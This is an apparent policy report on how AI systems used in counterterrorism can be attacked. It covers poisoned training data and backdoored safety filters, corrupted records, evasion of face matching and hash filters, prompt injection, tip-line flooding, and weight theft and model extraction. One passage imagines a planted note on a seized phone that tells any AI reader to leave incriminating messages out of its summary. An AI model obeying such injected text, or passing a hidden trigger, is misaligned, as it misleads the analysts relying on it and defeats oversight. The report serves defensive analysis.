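AI companies block dangerous requests to their chatbots with filters that read a text and score it, as a tip-scoring model does. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, trained such a filter to recognise questions about biological weapons and similar harms. They then added dangerous questions to the training data that contained a secret phrase and were labelled "harmless".

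About 32 poisoned examples were enough to make the filter let through nearly every dangerous question that contained the phrase, whether the training set had 8,000 examples or 33,000. A filter that Anthropic uses internally let through 67 of 100 test questions after training with 32 poisoned examples, and all of them with 128, though the team ran each of these trials only once. Some of the poisoned filters also became easier to fool in other ways, which might have alerted testers, but in several setups fairly small changes to the training data removed this side effect.

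This experiment is the closest published match to a poisoned triage model, but the number 32 doesn't apply to the FBI's tip scoring, which uses different data and probably a different kind of model. The trigger phrase also read like a natural reason to let a question pass. Most importantly, the attacker in this experiment is an insider who can edit the training data, and Bowers and colleagues don't suggest that an outsider could do the same.

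### Poison that looks harmless

Screening training data may not be enough to protect an agency. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that an AI model, given many attempts, had written training data that passed a screening system and still made a small research model misbehave.

Training data can be harmless alone but change a model's behavior when mixed with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a second copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the combined lists,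 the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

The explanation is probably that a model needs a contrast to learn from. In the 5,000 lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the German-speaking author. It mostly settles on the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple formula for T, the share of the hidden behaviour that the model picks up:

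T = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + qn))

As before, m is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively, through training, and c is much larger than a. The team chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a T of about 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. This shows how the effect could arise, but it doesn't confirm the explanation, because the team picked the constants.

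An experiment with handwritten digits helps to reconcile this result with the study by Souly and colleagues, in which clean data made little difference. The team put a white patch on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. On those digits, the patch worked as a trigger with or without clean data. The team had not poisoned the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, and for these, adding clean data raised the share of patched pictures that the model read as 7 from about 10% to about 60%. So an attacker may not need clean data to implant the exact behaviour shown in the poisoned examples, but clean data can help that behaviour spread to new cases.

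A careful agency that buys training examples from a supplier might train a trial model on those examples alone, find nothing wrong, and then combine them with its own tips. If the tips are similar in form to the purchased examples, they would supply the contrast that makes the poisoning work. General-purpose text had little or no such effect in most of the experiments. The experiments used small models and poisoned data that the team built itself, so we don't yet know whether this happens in a working system.

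### Four routes into an agency's model

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes attackers who only supply data from those who train the poisoned model themselves. Both kinds of attacker could reach a counterterrorism agency through a public base model, a general-purpose model that a supplier adapts for a particular job.

This is the route most open to outsiders, because such models learn from the public web. Hershkovitz describes a 2023 study by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, who estimated that about $60 would buy control of 0.01% of a widely used set of web images. They also estimated that well-timed edits to at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles could get into the copies that AI developers download. Banerjee and Aarne cite a real-world case in which a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed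 text in public code collections in 2025, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used those collections to train its R1 model. They say this let users get around the model's safety rules.

An attacker who poisons a web page can't easily target a particular agency, because he doesn't know which model it will choose or what further training that model will get. His text has to enter the model's training data and survive the later training, the agency has to pick that model, and the trigger has to appear in something the model reads. Even with a 50% chance at each of these four steps, which seems generous, he would succeed one time in 16.

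An attacker can improve his odds by publishing a finished model and waiting for someone to download it. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that others were still turning up a year later. These models carried ordinary malware that runs when someone opens the file. They are evidence that people upload malicious models and that some developers might download one, but not that anyone has distributed a model with a hidden bias about terrorism. The FBI's tools for searching seized devices are largely open source, so the origin of any model files they use matters.

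A supplier's fine-tuning data are harder for an attacker to reach, but an attack through them is easier to target. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) warns that such data may come from sources that nobody has fully vetted. An outsider would have to break into the supplier or get a job there, perhaps as a contractor labeling examples. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (2024), by the research group FAR.AI, places this attacker in the middle of a range. He can contaminate a dataset but can't decide what else goes into it, so he has less control than someone who builds the whole set. Experiments by Bowers and colleagues suggest that a few dozen examples could be enough for him. The FBI's February and September breaches make a break-in at a supplier plausible.

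Insiders are the main people who could corrupt a model through analysts' feedback. The FBI's tip-scoring model learns from reviewers' decisions, so a disloyal reviewer could mislead it by closing tips of a certain kind. Outsiders can't make those decisions, but anyone can phone in a hoax, and if reviewers rightly dismiss many similar hoaxes, the model may learn to score real tips that resemble them lower. A hoaxer has little control over the result, though, because genuine tips are worded by other people, such as the shopkeeper who called about Marsh.

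The last route is data from partner agencies. An attacker who steals the right login at any agency that feeds CopLink X might be able to add or change entries. It isn't public whether anyone trains models on these records, but tools that search them would return the false entries straight away.

### Changing the record instead of the model

Record corruption means altering the stored data that a system looks up, without changing the model. A face-matching system can match faces correctly and still name the wrong person if someone has swapped the names under two photographs. The attacker doesn't have to wait for retraining or guess how a model will behave, and can check the result by running a search.

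There is little public evidence that anyone has deliberately corrupted a counterterrorism database. The closest example is the anonymous report of tampering with federal court dockets. But one honest mistake shows how much damage a false entry can do. In 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport a few weeks later. Judge William Alsup, who ruled in her favour in 2014, wrote that bad information can spread through the government's linked databases "like a bad credit report that will never go away". He also found that the agent had learned of his mistake only in 2013, years into her lawsuit.

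Attackers can also exploit retrieval, because a language model will use a false document that seems relevant to the question. Much of the research literature also calls this poisoning, although the model doesn't change. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added five false texts to a store of millions for each question they chose, and the language model gave the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. As with the 250 documents, the size of the store gave little protection, because the search step picks the few texts that best match the question.

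Outsiders can get false material into a retrieval store without breaking in if the store includes public web pages. Hershkovitz reports that a Russian-linked network called Pravda ran more than 180 fake news sites, and that over 1,900 links to them appeared in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz also concludes that the network has poisoned the training data of major chatbots, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the links. A chatbot that repeats a Pravda story may have learned it in training or found it in a web search, and only the former is data poisoning. The difference hardly matters to an analyst who relies on the answer, because it contains the Pravda story either way.

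### How each kind of corruption would come to light

Three invented cases show how differently these attacks behave once they have worked.

Suppose a contractor who sympathises with Marsh's group labels old social media posts for a model that decides which posts reach FBI staff. He marks a few dozen threatening posts as harmless, all containing the same phrase. The finished model performs as well as usual in tests. A year later the group starts using the phrase, and all its posts score below the threshold. Nothing alerts staff, because the posts are among thousands they don't have to read. If staff check a random 1% of rejected posts and the group writes 20, the chance that they see at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Even then, a single bad score could be an ordinary mistake. To suspect a backdoor, staff would need to find several such posts and notice that they share a phrase.

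Now suppose someone uses a stolen password to delete Marsh from a terrorist watchlist. At the border, the officer's search finds nothing and the officer lets him through, even though the software worked correctly. Anyone who compares the list with last week's copy will find the deletion, and a log of changes should show which account made it. But a weekly comparison won't catch the deletion in time if Marsh flies the next morning.

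In the last case, the group posts a fake local news story about a farewell party for Marsh, who is supposedly moving to Canada. A tool that collects public web pages copies the story into the FBI's document store. When an analyst asks where Marsh lives, the language model answers that he has moved to Canada. If the answer cites the story, the analyst can open it and may wonder why a small news site has only one article. Without a citation, she sees only a confident answer and has no reason to doubt it. She is most likely to be misled when little else in the store mentions Marsh, because then nothing contradicts the fake story.

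The repairs also differ. Staff can restore a deleted entry in minutes and remove a fake article almost as fast, but they also have to find every summary and decision that relied on the article. A backdoor is harder to remove because it is spread across the model's weights. The surest repair is to retrain the model on data the agency trusts, which provenance records would help it identify. Corrupted records can also poison a model if an agency retrains it on them before anyone notices the changes.

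### How far to believe the warnings

Hershkovitz warns that enemies could poison the public models and datasets that intelligence agencies build on, and plant hidden triggers that stay dormant until a crisis. The report comes from the Institute for National Security Studies, a think tank in Tel Aviv, with support from Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the defence ministry's research arm. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar case about the United States. They worry that intelligence analysts could come to rely on systems that systematically underestimate an adversary, and they include terrorist organisations among the possible attackers.

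Data poisoning is real, but the warnings in both reports go further than their evidence. Hershkovitz writes that data poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four "real-world" cases. Two are Tay and the Pravda network. The other two, the study of web datasets and an experiment on a model that predicts doses of a blood thinner, are demonstrations by researchers. None involves a counterterrorism system. Banerjee and Aarne take the 250-document study to suggest that a small number of documents can poison language models of any size, although Anthropic itself says this is unclear above 13 billion weights. Their DeepSeek case is better evidence because people actually used the model. But the poisoning loosened the model's safety rules for people who wanted them loosened, which is very different from misleading an analyst who doesn't know about the trigger.

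There is no publicly known case of a poisoned counterterrorism model, which is a fair objection to claims that such attacks are already common. It is a weaker reason to relax, because a good backdoor produces no symptoms until someone uses it, and an agency that found one would probably classify the discovery. But that explanation could excuse a lack of evidence indefinitely. A useful test would be to poison a realistic copy of a tip-scoring system, from raw tips to the examiner's screen, and see whether the backdoor survives and whether anyone notices, but no such test is public.

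Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, argue that academic attacks on AI often ignore how real systems operate and may fail against them. They add that an attacker who already has access to the network can usually get what he wants by simpler means. This seems right for most attackers. Someone who can edit a triage model's training data may well be able to lower one tip's score or delete one record directly, with a far more certain result.

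Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who can't get into the agency, or who wants an effect that lasts for years and covers many cases. A foreign intelligence service fits that description better than a terrorist cell does. A service can plant text on the web or place a contractor at a supplier, then wait to see whether it works. Marsh's group plans to attack next month, so it has no use for a backdoor that might reach the FBI in two years.

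## Can the material under investigation deceive the AI that reads it?

Marsh can influence what the FBI's AI reads about him without poisoning a model, because he wrote much of it himself. Unlike a payroll program, which reads records that the employer created, a counterterrorism agency's software reads tips that anyone can send, posts that suspects wrote, phones they carried and camera images of faces they can cover or paint. The agency can't refuse this material, because searching hostile content is its job. People already use crude tricks to hide from automated systems, but almost all the evidence on more sophisticated deception comes from experiments.

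### Evasion

Evasion means altering an input so that a working model misreads it. The methods can be very simple. Some people cut or burn their fingertips to defeat fingerprint matching. Others write "7amas" for "Hamas", which The National Interest's *The Terrorist Threat Washington Isn’t Hearing* (2026) describes as a common way past content filters. The writer and colleagues found more than 550 pro-Hamas songs on SoundCloud, an audio platform that had done well at removing Islamic State and al-Qaeda propaganda. The same spelling trick would work for any group, so the difference in removal probably has more to do with the platform's rules or priorities than with its filters.

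Researchers have a more systematic method, which is roughly training in reverse. Instead of adjusting the weights to reduce the loss, or error, the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the example to increase it:

max ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

As before, θ is the weights, f(x; θ) is the model's answer for input x, and ℓ is the loss. The correct answer is y, and δ is the change the attacker makes. The size of that change, ‖δ‖, has to stay below a limit ε, which the attacker sets low enough for people to overlook the change.

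Small changes to individual pixels can have a large combined effect because a picture has so many of them. Suppose a matching program gives Marsh's photograph a score of 560 and reports a match at 500 or above. Making one pixel slightly lighter or darker moves the score by 0.01. But an attacker who picks the right direction for each of 10,000 pixels lowers the score by 100, to 460, and the program no longer reports a match. Someone who has the model's weights can calculate those directions. Anyone else has to send the system many test images, or design the change on a similar model and hope that it also works on the real one.

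### Faces

On a real face, the change has to be made with paint, cloth or light, and it has to work from more than one angle. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, traces these physical attacks back to patterned eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass as someone else. Researchers have since tried face masks, bandages and 3D-printed shapes. According to the survey, making an attack work on a commercial system that the attacker doesn't know and can't test remains a central difficulty.

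Attacks also tend to be weaker in the physical world than in digital tests. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues designed chevron and stripe patterns that people can paint on their faces in five to ten minutes. When an AI image generator added the best pattern to photographs, the average accuracy of ten face recognition models fell to 26%. When 20 volunteers wore the same pattern, average accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 80.2%. Five of the models stayed above 90%, including all three that use transformers, a newer design.

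Borsukiewicz and colleagues took their photographs in good light, which helped the models, and they suspect that the paint would impair recognition more in a search through a huge collection of faces. They also concede that covering the face is usually simpler and hides it better. A surveillance team could easily spot a man with chevrons painted across his cheeks.

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, had more success against a commercial camera whose software they couldn't inspect. Each volunteer held a smartphone near the mouth, displaying a pattern the team had computed for that person's face using three public models. The camera failed to identify the volunteers correctly in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for earlier patterns. The test had only five volunteers, who stood in front of the camera on purpose. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial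 Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a physical patch that deceived a leading model, and then a second one, though its designers had no inside knowledge of the first.

Some face recognition systems also check for masks and doctored photographs. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes a way to deceive both the face matching and these checks, using a reflection between the face and the camera, as in a 19th-century stage illusion. The method worked to varying degrees on five open-source recognition models, three programs that detect masks and similar fakes, and four that detect morphs (pictures that blend two people's faces).

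None of these teams tested the FBI's face-matching system, so its resistance to such attacks isn't public. If an attack succeeded, the system would return its usual ranked list of candidates without an error message, but strangers would be at the top and Marsh would be far down or missing. The examiner would have to consider that none of the top candidates is the man in the picture.

### Known terrorist images

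Much terrorist propaganda consists of copies of old material, which software can recognise without understanding it. Technology companies share a database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of such material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation. At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Of those hashes, 90,772 are labelled as relating to one attack, the 2019 shootings at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. When a user uploads a file, the platform compares its hash with the database and flags a match for human review.

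An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel does, which makes it useless against someone who crops the picture. A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. The software reports a match when

s(h(r), h(q)) ≥ τ

where r is the known image, q is the new one, h computes the hash, s measures how similar two hashes are, and τ is the threshold. The attacker wants a version of q that looks the same to people but falls below τ.

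Earlier researchers had found two widely used methods, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ, vulnerable to this. But *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) argues that, in their tests, they paid too little attention to how much the attack distorts the picture and how many tries it takes.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured evasion across eight newer hashes that use trained models. Attackers who knew everything about the hash and its threshold evaded matching 98.6% of the time. Those without that knowledge succeeded 20.6% of the time, though the rate ranged from zero to 73% depending on the hash. One of the eight hashes matched every pair of unrelated pictures, so its resistance to evasion is of little use.

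The same team's defence cut the two success rates to 11.8% and 1.3%, but half of it is a small change to the original image before publication. A news agency could do this to protect its photographs, but Islamic State won't do it to its videos. The other half compares many slightly noisy versions of the two pictures and takes the most common result. It can be used on any image, but alone it left the success rates at 43.8% and 18%. Those are the relevant figures for terrorist material, and they mean that an outsider's chances hardly change.

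A failed match in the shared database affects the FBI only indirectly, because only GIFCT and its member companies can use the database. A platform's report can start an investigation, as Google's did in the North Carolina case, in which a man allegedly threatened to shoot children. If a platform's software misses an altered video and no user complains about it, the platform has nothing to report.

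### The Cellebrite precedent

Material on a seized phone can, in principle, take over the program that examines it, not just evade detection. This danger predates today's language models. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells software that police use to copy a phone's contents and display them in searchable form. In late 2020 it announced that the software could handle data from the messaging app Signal.

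Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, responded the following April in *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective* (moxie0, 2021). He reported that a specially made file inside any app on a phone could run commands on the examiner's computer when Cellebrite's software scanned it. Those commands could alter the report on that phone and every other past or future report on the computer without leaving a detectable trace. One component of the software dated from 2012 and had missed more than a hundred security updates.

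Signal was not a neutral party, and Marlinspike hinted that the app would start placing such files on some users' phones. His published video showed only a harmless message on the examiner's screen. The larger claim is still plausible, because a file that can run any command can presumably also edit reports. Stanford CIS (2021), a law and technology centre, pointed out that the flaw undermined the purpose of such tools, which is to produce evidence that courts can rely on.

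Marlinspike explained that examination software has to read files in many formats, and that the phone's apps or owner control what those files contain. Any mistake in how the software reads them could give an attacker a way in. Programmers can at least fix such mistakes one by one.

### Prompt injection

Ordinary sentences can mislead a language model. Prompt injection is text inside a document or web page that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. Suppose Marsh keeps a note on his phone in which he tells any AI reader that the messages about the market concern a football match and don't belong in a summary. The FBI seizes the phone and asks a language model to summarise 60,000 messages. The model may report the note's contents, or it may follow the note and leave the messages about the market out of its summary.

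David C explains why this happens in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. In an older attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by telling the database which part is the command and which part is only data.

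A language model has no such division. It receives the agency's request and Marsh's messages as one stream of text and repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word. Developers can mark the untrusted part and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. This makes the model less likely to follow the note's instructions, but it still might. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

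The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that injections are hard to defend against because they come in content that neither the user nor the developer controls. An ordinary company can reduce the danger by keeping strangers' documents away from its AI, but an agency examining Marsh's phone doesn't have that option.

The damage an injection does depends on what the model can do. If it only writes summaries, Marsh's note can make one misleading, but the original messages are still on the phone. An agent who checks them will find the market, and will also find the note, which prosecutors could use as evidence against Marsh. The risk is that nobody checks, because the agency bought the tool to save people from reading 60,000 messages. A false document in a retrieval store can mislead an analyst in much the same way, but it does so by supplying false facts and doesn't need to contain an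 instruction.

A model that can use tools is more dangerous. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to those tools. Suppose an AI agent reads online tips and can close the ones it classifies as unimportant. Anyone can fill in the tip form, so anyone can try to get the agent to close other people's tips. He favours giving a model no more power than the person whose text it is reading. A model reading Marsh's phone would then have no access to the FBI's databases. This is safe but makes the model far less useful for connecting him with other suspects.

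### How often injection works

There is no publicly documented prompt injection against a police or intelligence system. The measurements come from tests on commercial models and changed a lot within about a year.

By mid-2025, attacks that used a fixed text no longer worked on the leading models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes how, that autumn, researchers let an AI revise the text after each failure and broke through twelve defences, raising success rates from nearly zero to more than 90%.

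In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To win, an attacker usually had to make the model both do something harmful and hide it from the user. One scenario is worryingly similar to tip triage. A user asks an assistant which emails are urgent, and a marketing email contains instructions to mark an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

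Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for a single-step attack, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. But attackers can keep trying, and even at 0.5%, a thousand planted messages would succeed five times on average. At least one attacker broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

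Newer models did better against known methods. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that none of 140 multi-step attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and 40 attempts to reproduce well-known earlier attacks also failed. With no successes in 140 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. The result is also weak evidence of how the models would handle new kinds of attack.

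Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested that kind of attacker in November 2026. They set 16 AI agents to work together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes about what had nearly worked. The agents had up to 320 tries to make the target model perform an action unrelated to its task. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the target models resisted in the following number of scenarios:

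| Target model | Resisted the first 150 tries | Resisted all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 of 100 | 66 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

The attacker's ability mattered a great deal. When the attacker used the weaker Gemini Flash models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 tries in every scenario. Better models therefore improve both defence and attack, so an agency that keeps an old model while attackers get new ones will become more vulnerable.

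The last three models in the table have downloadable weights, so an agency could run them on its own machines and keep its files away from cloud providers. All three are Chinese, which makes them an unlikely choice for the FBI, and the test included no American model with downloadable weights. Running a model on the agency's own machines does not by itself make it hard to deceive.

The figures in the table probably exaggerate the danger to a well-built system. The team switched off the defences that Google places around its models, and chose mostly harmless target actions, such as recording someone's vital signs, which a model has less reason to refuse. In a separate test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with the defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. The scenarios were different too, so the gap between 6 of 80 and 99 of 100 doesn't measure how much the defences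 help.

Marsh is also in a worse position than the attackers in these tests. He writes his note once, doesn't know which model will read it and never learns whether it worked. He could practise on public models, which can help. In the competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A single note on a phone would still probably fail against a current leading model. Online tips give an attacker a better chance, because he can send hundreds of them.

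### Flooding the tip line

An attacker can also defeat triage without deceiving the model about any real tip, by giving it too many false ones. Suppose a triage model puts 90% of urgent tips among the 200 that staff read first. Marsh's group then sends 2,000 false tips that score as high as those 200. The 200 places at the front now have 2,200 candidates, so the chance that staff read an urgent tip among the first 200 falls to

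0.9 × 200/2,200 ≈ 8%

This assumes that all the false tips arrive before staff start reading, that the order among the 2,200 is random, and that staff still read only 200 in the first round. It also assumes that the flood doesn't change the scores of genuine tips. Staff still reach the urgent tips, but later. If they read 200 an hour, an urgent tip near the front of the queue waits half an hour on average without the flood and five and a half hours with it.

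The numbers are invented, but people have flooded official hotlines before. In 2017, callers tied up a new line at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement with reports of space aliens. A triage model would score such jokes low. The group needs 2,000 believable threats, which used to take a lot of writing but which a language model can now produce quickly. Volume alone might not reveal the flood, because the FBI's centre receives about 4,300 tips on an average day, and 2,000 more would make 6,300, fewer than on its busiest reported day.

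*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) lists another way to overload an AI system, the energy-latency attack, in which crafted inputs make the model use far more computing time than usual. This attack would slow the scoring itself, while a flood of false tips mainly uses up staff time.

Duplicate detection, software that groups near-identical tips so that staff read each group once, can undo much of the damage. If r false tips remain after grouping, the chance becomes 0.9 × 200/(200 + r). When all 2,000 are copies of one text, r is 1 and the chance returns to almost 90%. If a language model has worded each tip differently and the software catches only half, r is 1,000 and the chance is 15%. Catching 90% of them raises it only to 45%. Sun and colleagues showed that people can evade duplicate detection for images, but their results don't show how well evasion would work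 for tips.

Grouping similar calls can also hide corroboration. If five other shoppers report Marsh after the shopkeeper does, the six calls will look much alike, but six independent witnesses are a good reason to take a threat seriously. The software should show the examiner how many calls it has grouped and where they came from, because six calls from one internet address may all come from one person.

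## What can be stolen from the model itself?

Marsh's group could evade a triage model far more reliably if it had a copy to practise on. A thief can copy the model's weights or use model extraction, which means asking the model many questions and training an imitation on its answers. Some thieves would rather have the training data, parts of which can also be recovered through the model. AI companies have had weights leaked and have accused rivals of copying their models' abilities, but nobody has publicly reported any of these thefts from a counterterrorism agency.

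### What a thief can do with a copy

If the group has a copy of the model that decides which social media posts reach FBI staff, it can draft a call for volunteers, run it through the copy and keep changing a few words until the score falls below the threshold. Testing drafts by posting them online would leave a record of every attempt and might prompt a visit from an agent, but testing them on the copy leaves no trace at the bureau. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which an imitation of a text classifier helped an attacker find an input that the live classifier misread.

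The group can also work out what the bureau looks for by taking a post that scores high and changing one detail at a time. If the score drops sharply when "street market" becomes "car park", the model probably gives weight to crowded places. If the same threat scores much lower in another language, the group has found a gap that the bureau may not know about.

Someone who steals a face-matching model can test disguises at home, which removes the main obstacle to deceiving a commercial system. But Marsh couldn't use the model to find out whether he is on a watchlist, because it is trained to compare faces in general, usually on pictures of strangers, and the watchlist photographs are stored in a separate database.

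A stolen copy of the model loses value when the agency retrains the original or changes the threshold. A low score also does much less to hide a tip where people eventually read every one.

### Copying the weights

Stealing the weights means copying a file, and attackers can reach that file mostly by the same methods used to break into the FBI's networks. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and found that attackers had already used the vast majority against real systems. One method is to look for a second copy of the weights with weaker protection.

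The best-known leaks came from copies outside the developer's own systems. Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers in February 2023, and about a week later it was on public file-sharing networks. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French AI company, said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. An agency that runs a model on its own machines to keep its files private also has to guard its copy of the model.

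Using a model without permission is a lesser theft than taking its weights, because the developer can still contain it. In an incident that came to light in April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw to use several Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took the weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

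The largest models fill terabytes, which RAND expected to make their theft easier to notice. At 100 megabits per second, a terabyte takes about 22 hours to copy. A triage model may be far smaller. One common kind of text classifier has about 110 million weights. At two bytes each, they fill 220 megabytes, which would take less than 20 seconds to copy over the same connection. The size of the FBI's tip-scoring model isn't public. If it is similarly small, a limit on how fast data can leave the network, one of the main safeguards for the largest models, would hardly protect it.

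### How well developers guard their weights

RAND defined five security levels for model weights, according to the attackers that a system can likely stop:

| Level | Attackers a system can likely stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
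| SL4 | Leading states' hackers in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

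The public estimates of developers' security are personal judgements, not audits. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart put most leading developers at the end of SL2 and on their way to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* called the leading companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4. That is slow progress if AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months, the rate given in a British government assessment that the paper cites.

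If these estimates are right, a terrorist group probably couldn't steal a leading developer's weights, but a determined state probably could. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is consistent with this. The company aims for strong protection against "most attackers'" attempts to steal weights but says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Its target date for broadly hardening its systems is July 2027. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry.

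Thiergart also co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. It would require developers to cut the network off from the outside world and physically limit how fast data can leave the rooms that hold the weights. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon, so the idea may be more practical than it looked in May. But in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo thought the United States would still be "years away" from such protection if national security depended on it tomorrow.

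### Rebuilding a model from its answers

Model extraction can work without a break-in. According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), an attacker needs a model that accepts his queries, valid inputs, enough queries, visible outputs and a computer to train the imitation on. Someone who phones the FBI's tip line lacks visible outputs because he never sees the triage model's score. The people who could extract that model are mostly employees, suppliers' staff and anyone using their logins. A face-matching model is more exposed if its maker sells the same product to ordinary companies, because an attacker can become a customer.

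How much the screen shows makes a big difference. Suppose a model adds up points for d yes-or-no questions:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here s is the score, each x is 1 for yes and 0 for no, each w is the number of points for a yes, and b is the score when every answer is no. The attacker first submits a form with every answer no, which gives him b. He then changes one answer at a time to yes and notes how much the score rises. If there are d questions, he has the whole model after d + 1 forms. The FBI's old survey on terrorism suspects had 48 questions, so if its formula were this simple, 49 forms would be enough.

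Showing only "high" or "low" instead of an exact score makes an attacker use more queries but doesn't necessarily stop the attack. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces this kind of attack to Tramèr and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that a moderate number of queries could reproduce several simple types of model with high fidelity.

Nobody can solve for the billions of weights in a large language model this way. The closest public result is a 2024 experiment in which Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. Attackers therefore imitate a large model's behaviour instead, by collecting its answers and training a smaller model to produce similar ones.

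How closely a copy must match the original model depends on the thief's purpose. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) distinguishes a copy that is as accurate as the original from one that gives the same answers. A rival company needs only an accurate copy, but Marsh's group needs one that gives the same answers, including the same mistakes, because it is looking for threats that the real model misses.

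Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested six extraction attacks under matched conditions, using a model with 70 billion weights as the target and one with 8 billion as the imitator. The best attack depended on whether they measured the imitator's ability or its similarity to the target. They gave attackers between 100 and 10,000 queries, and more queries didn't reliably produce a better copy. Ten thousand queries is just over two days' worth of FBI tips, so query volume alone might not reveal someone misusing an employee's login.

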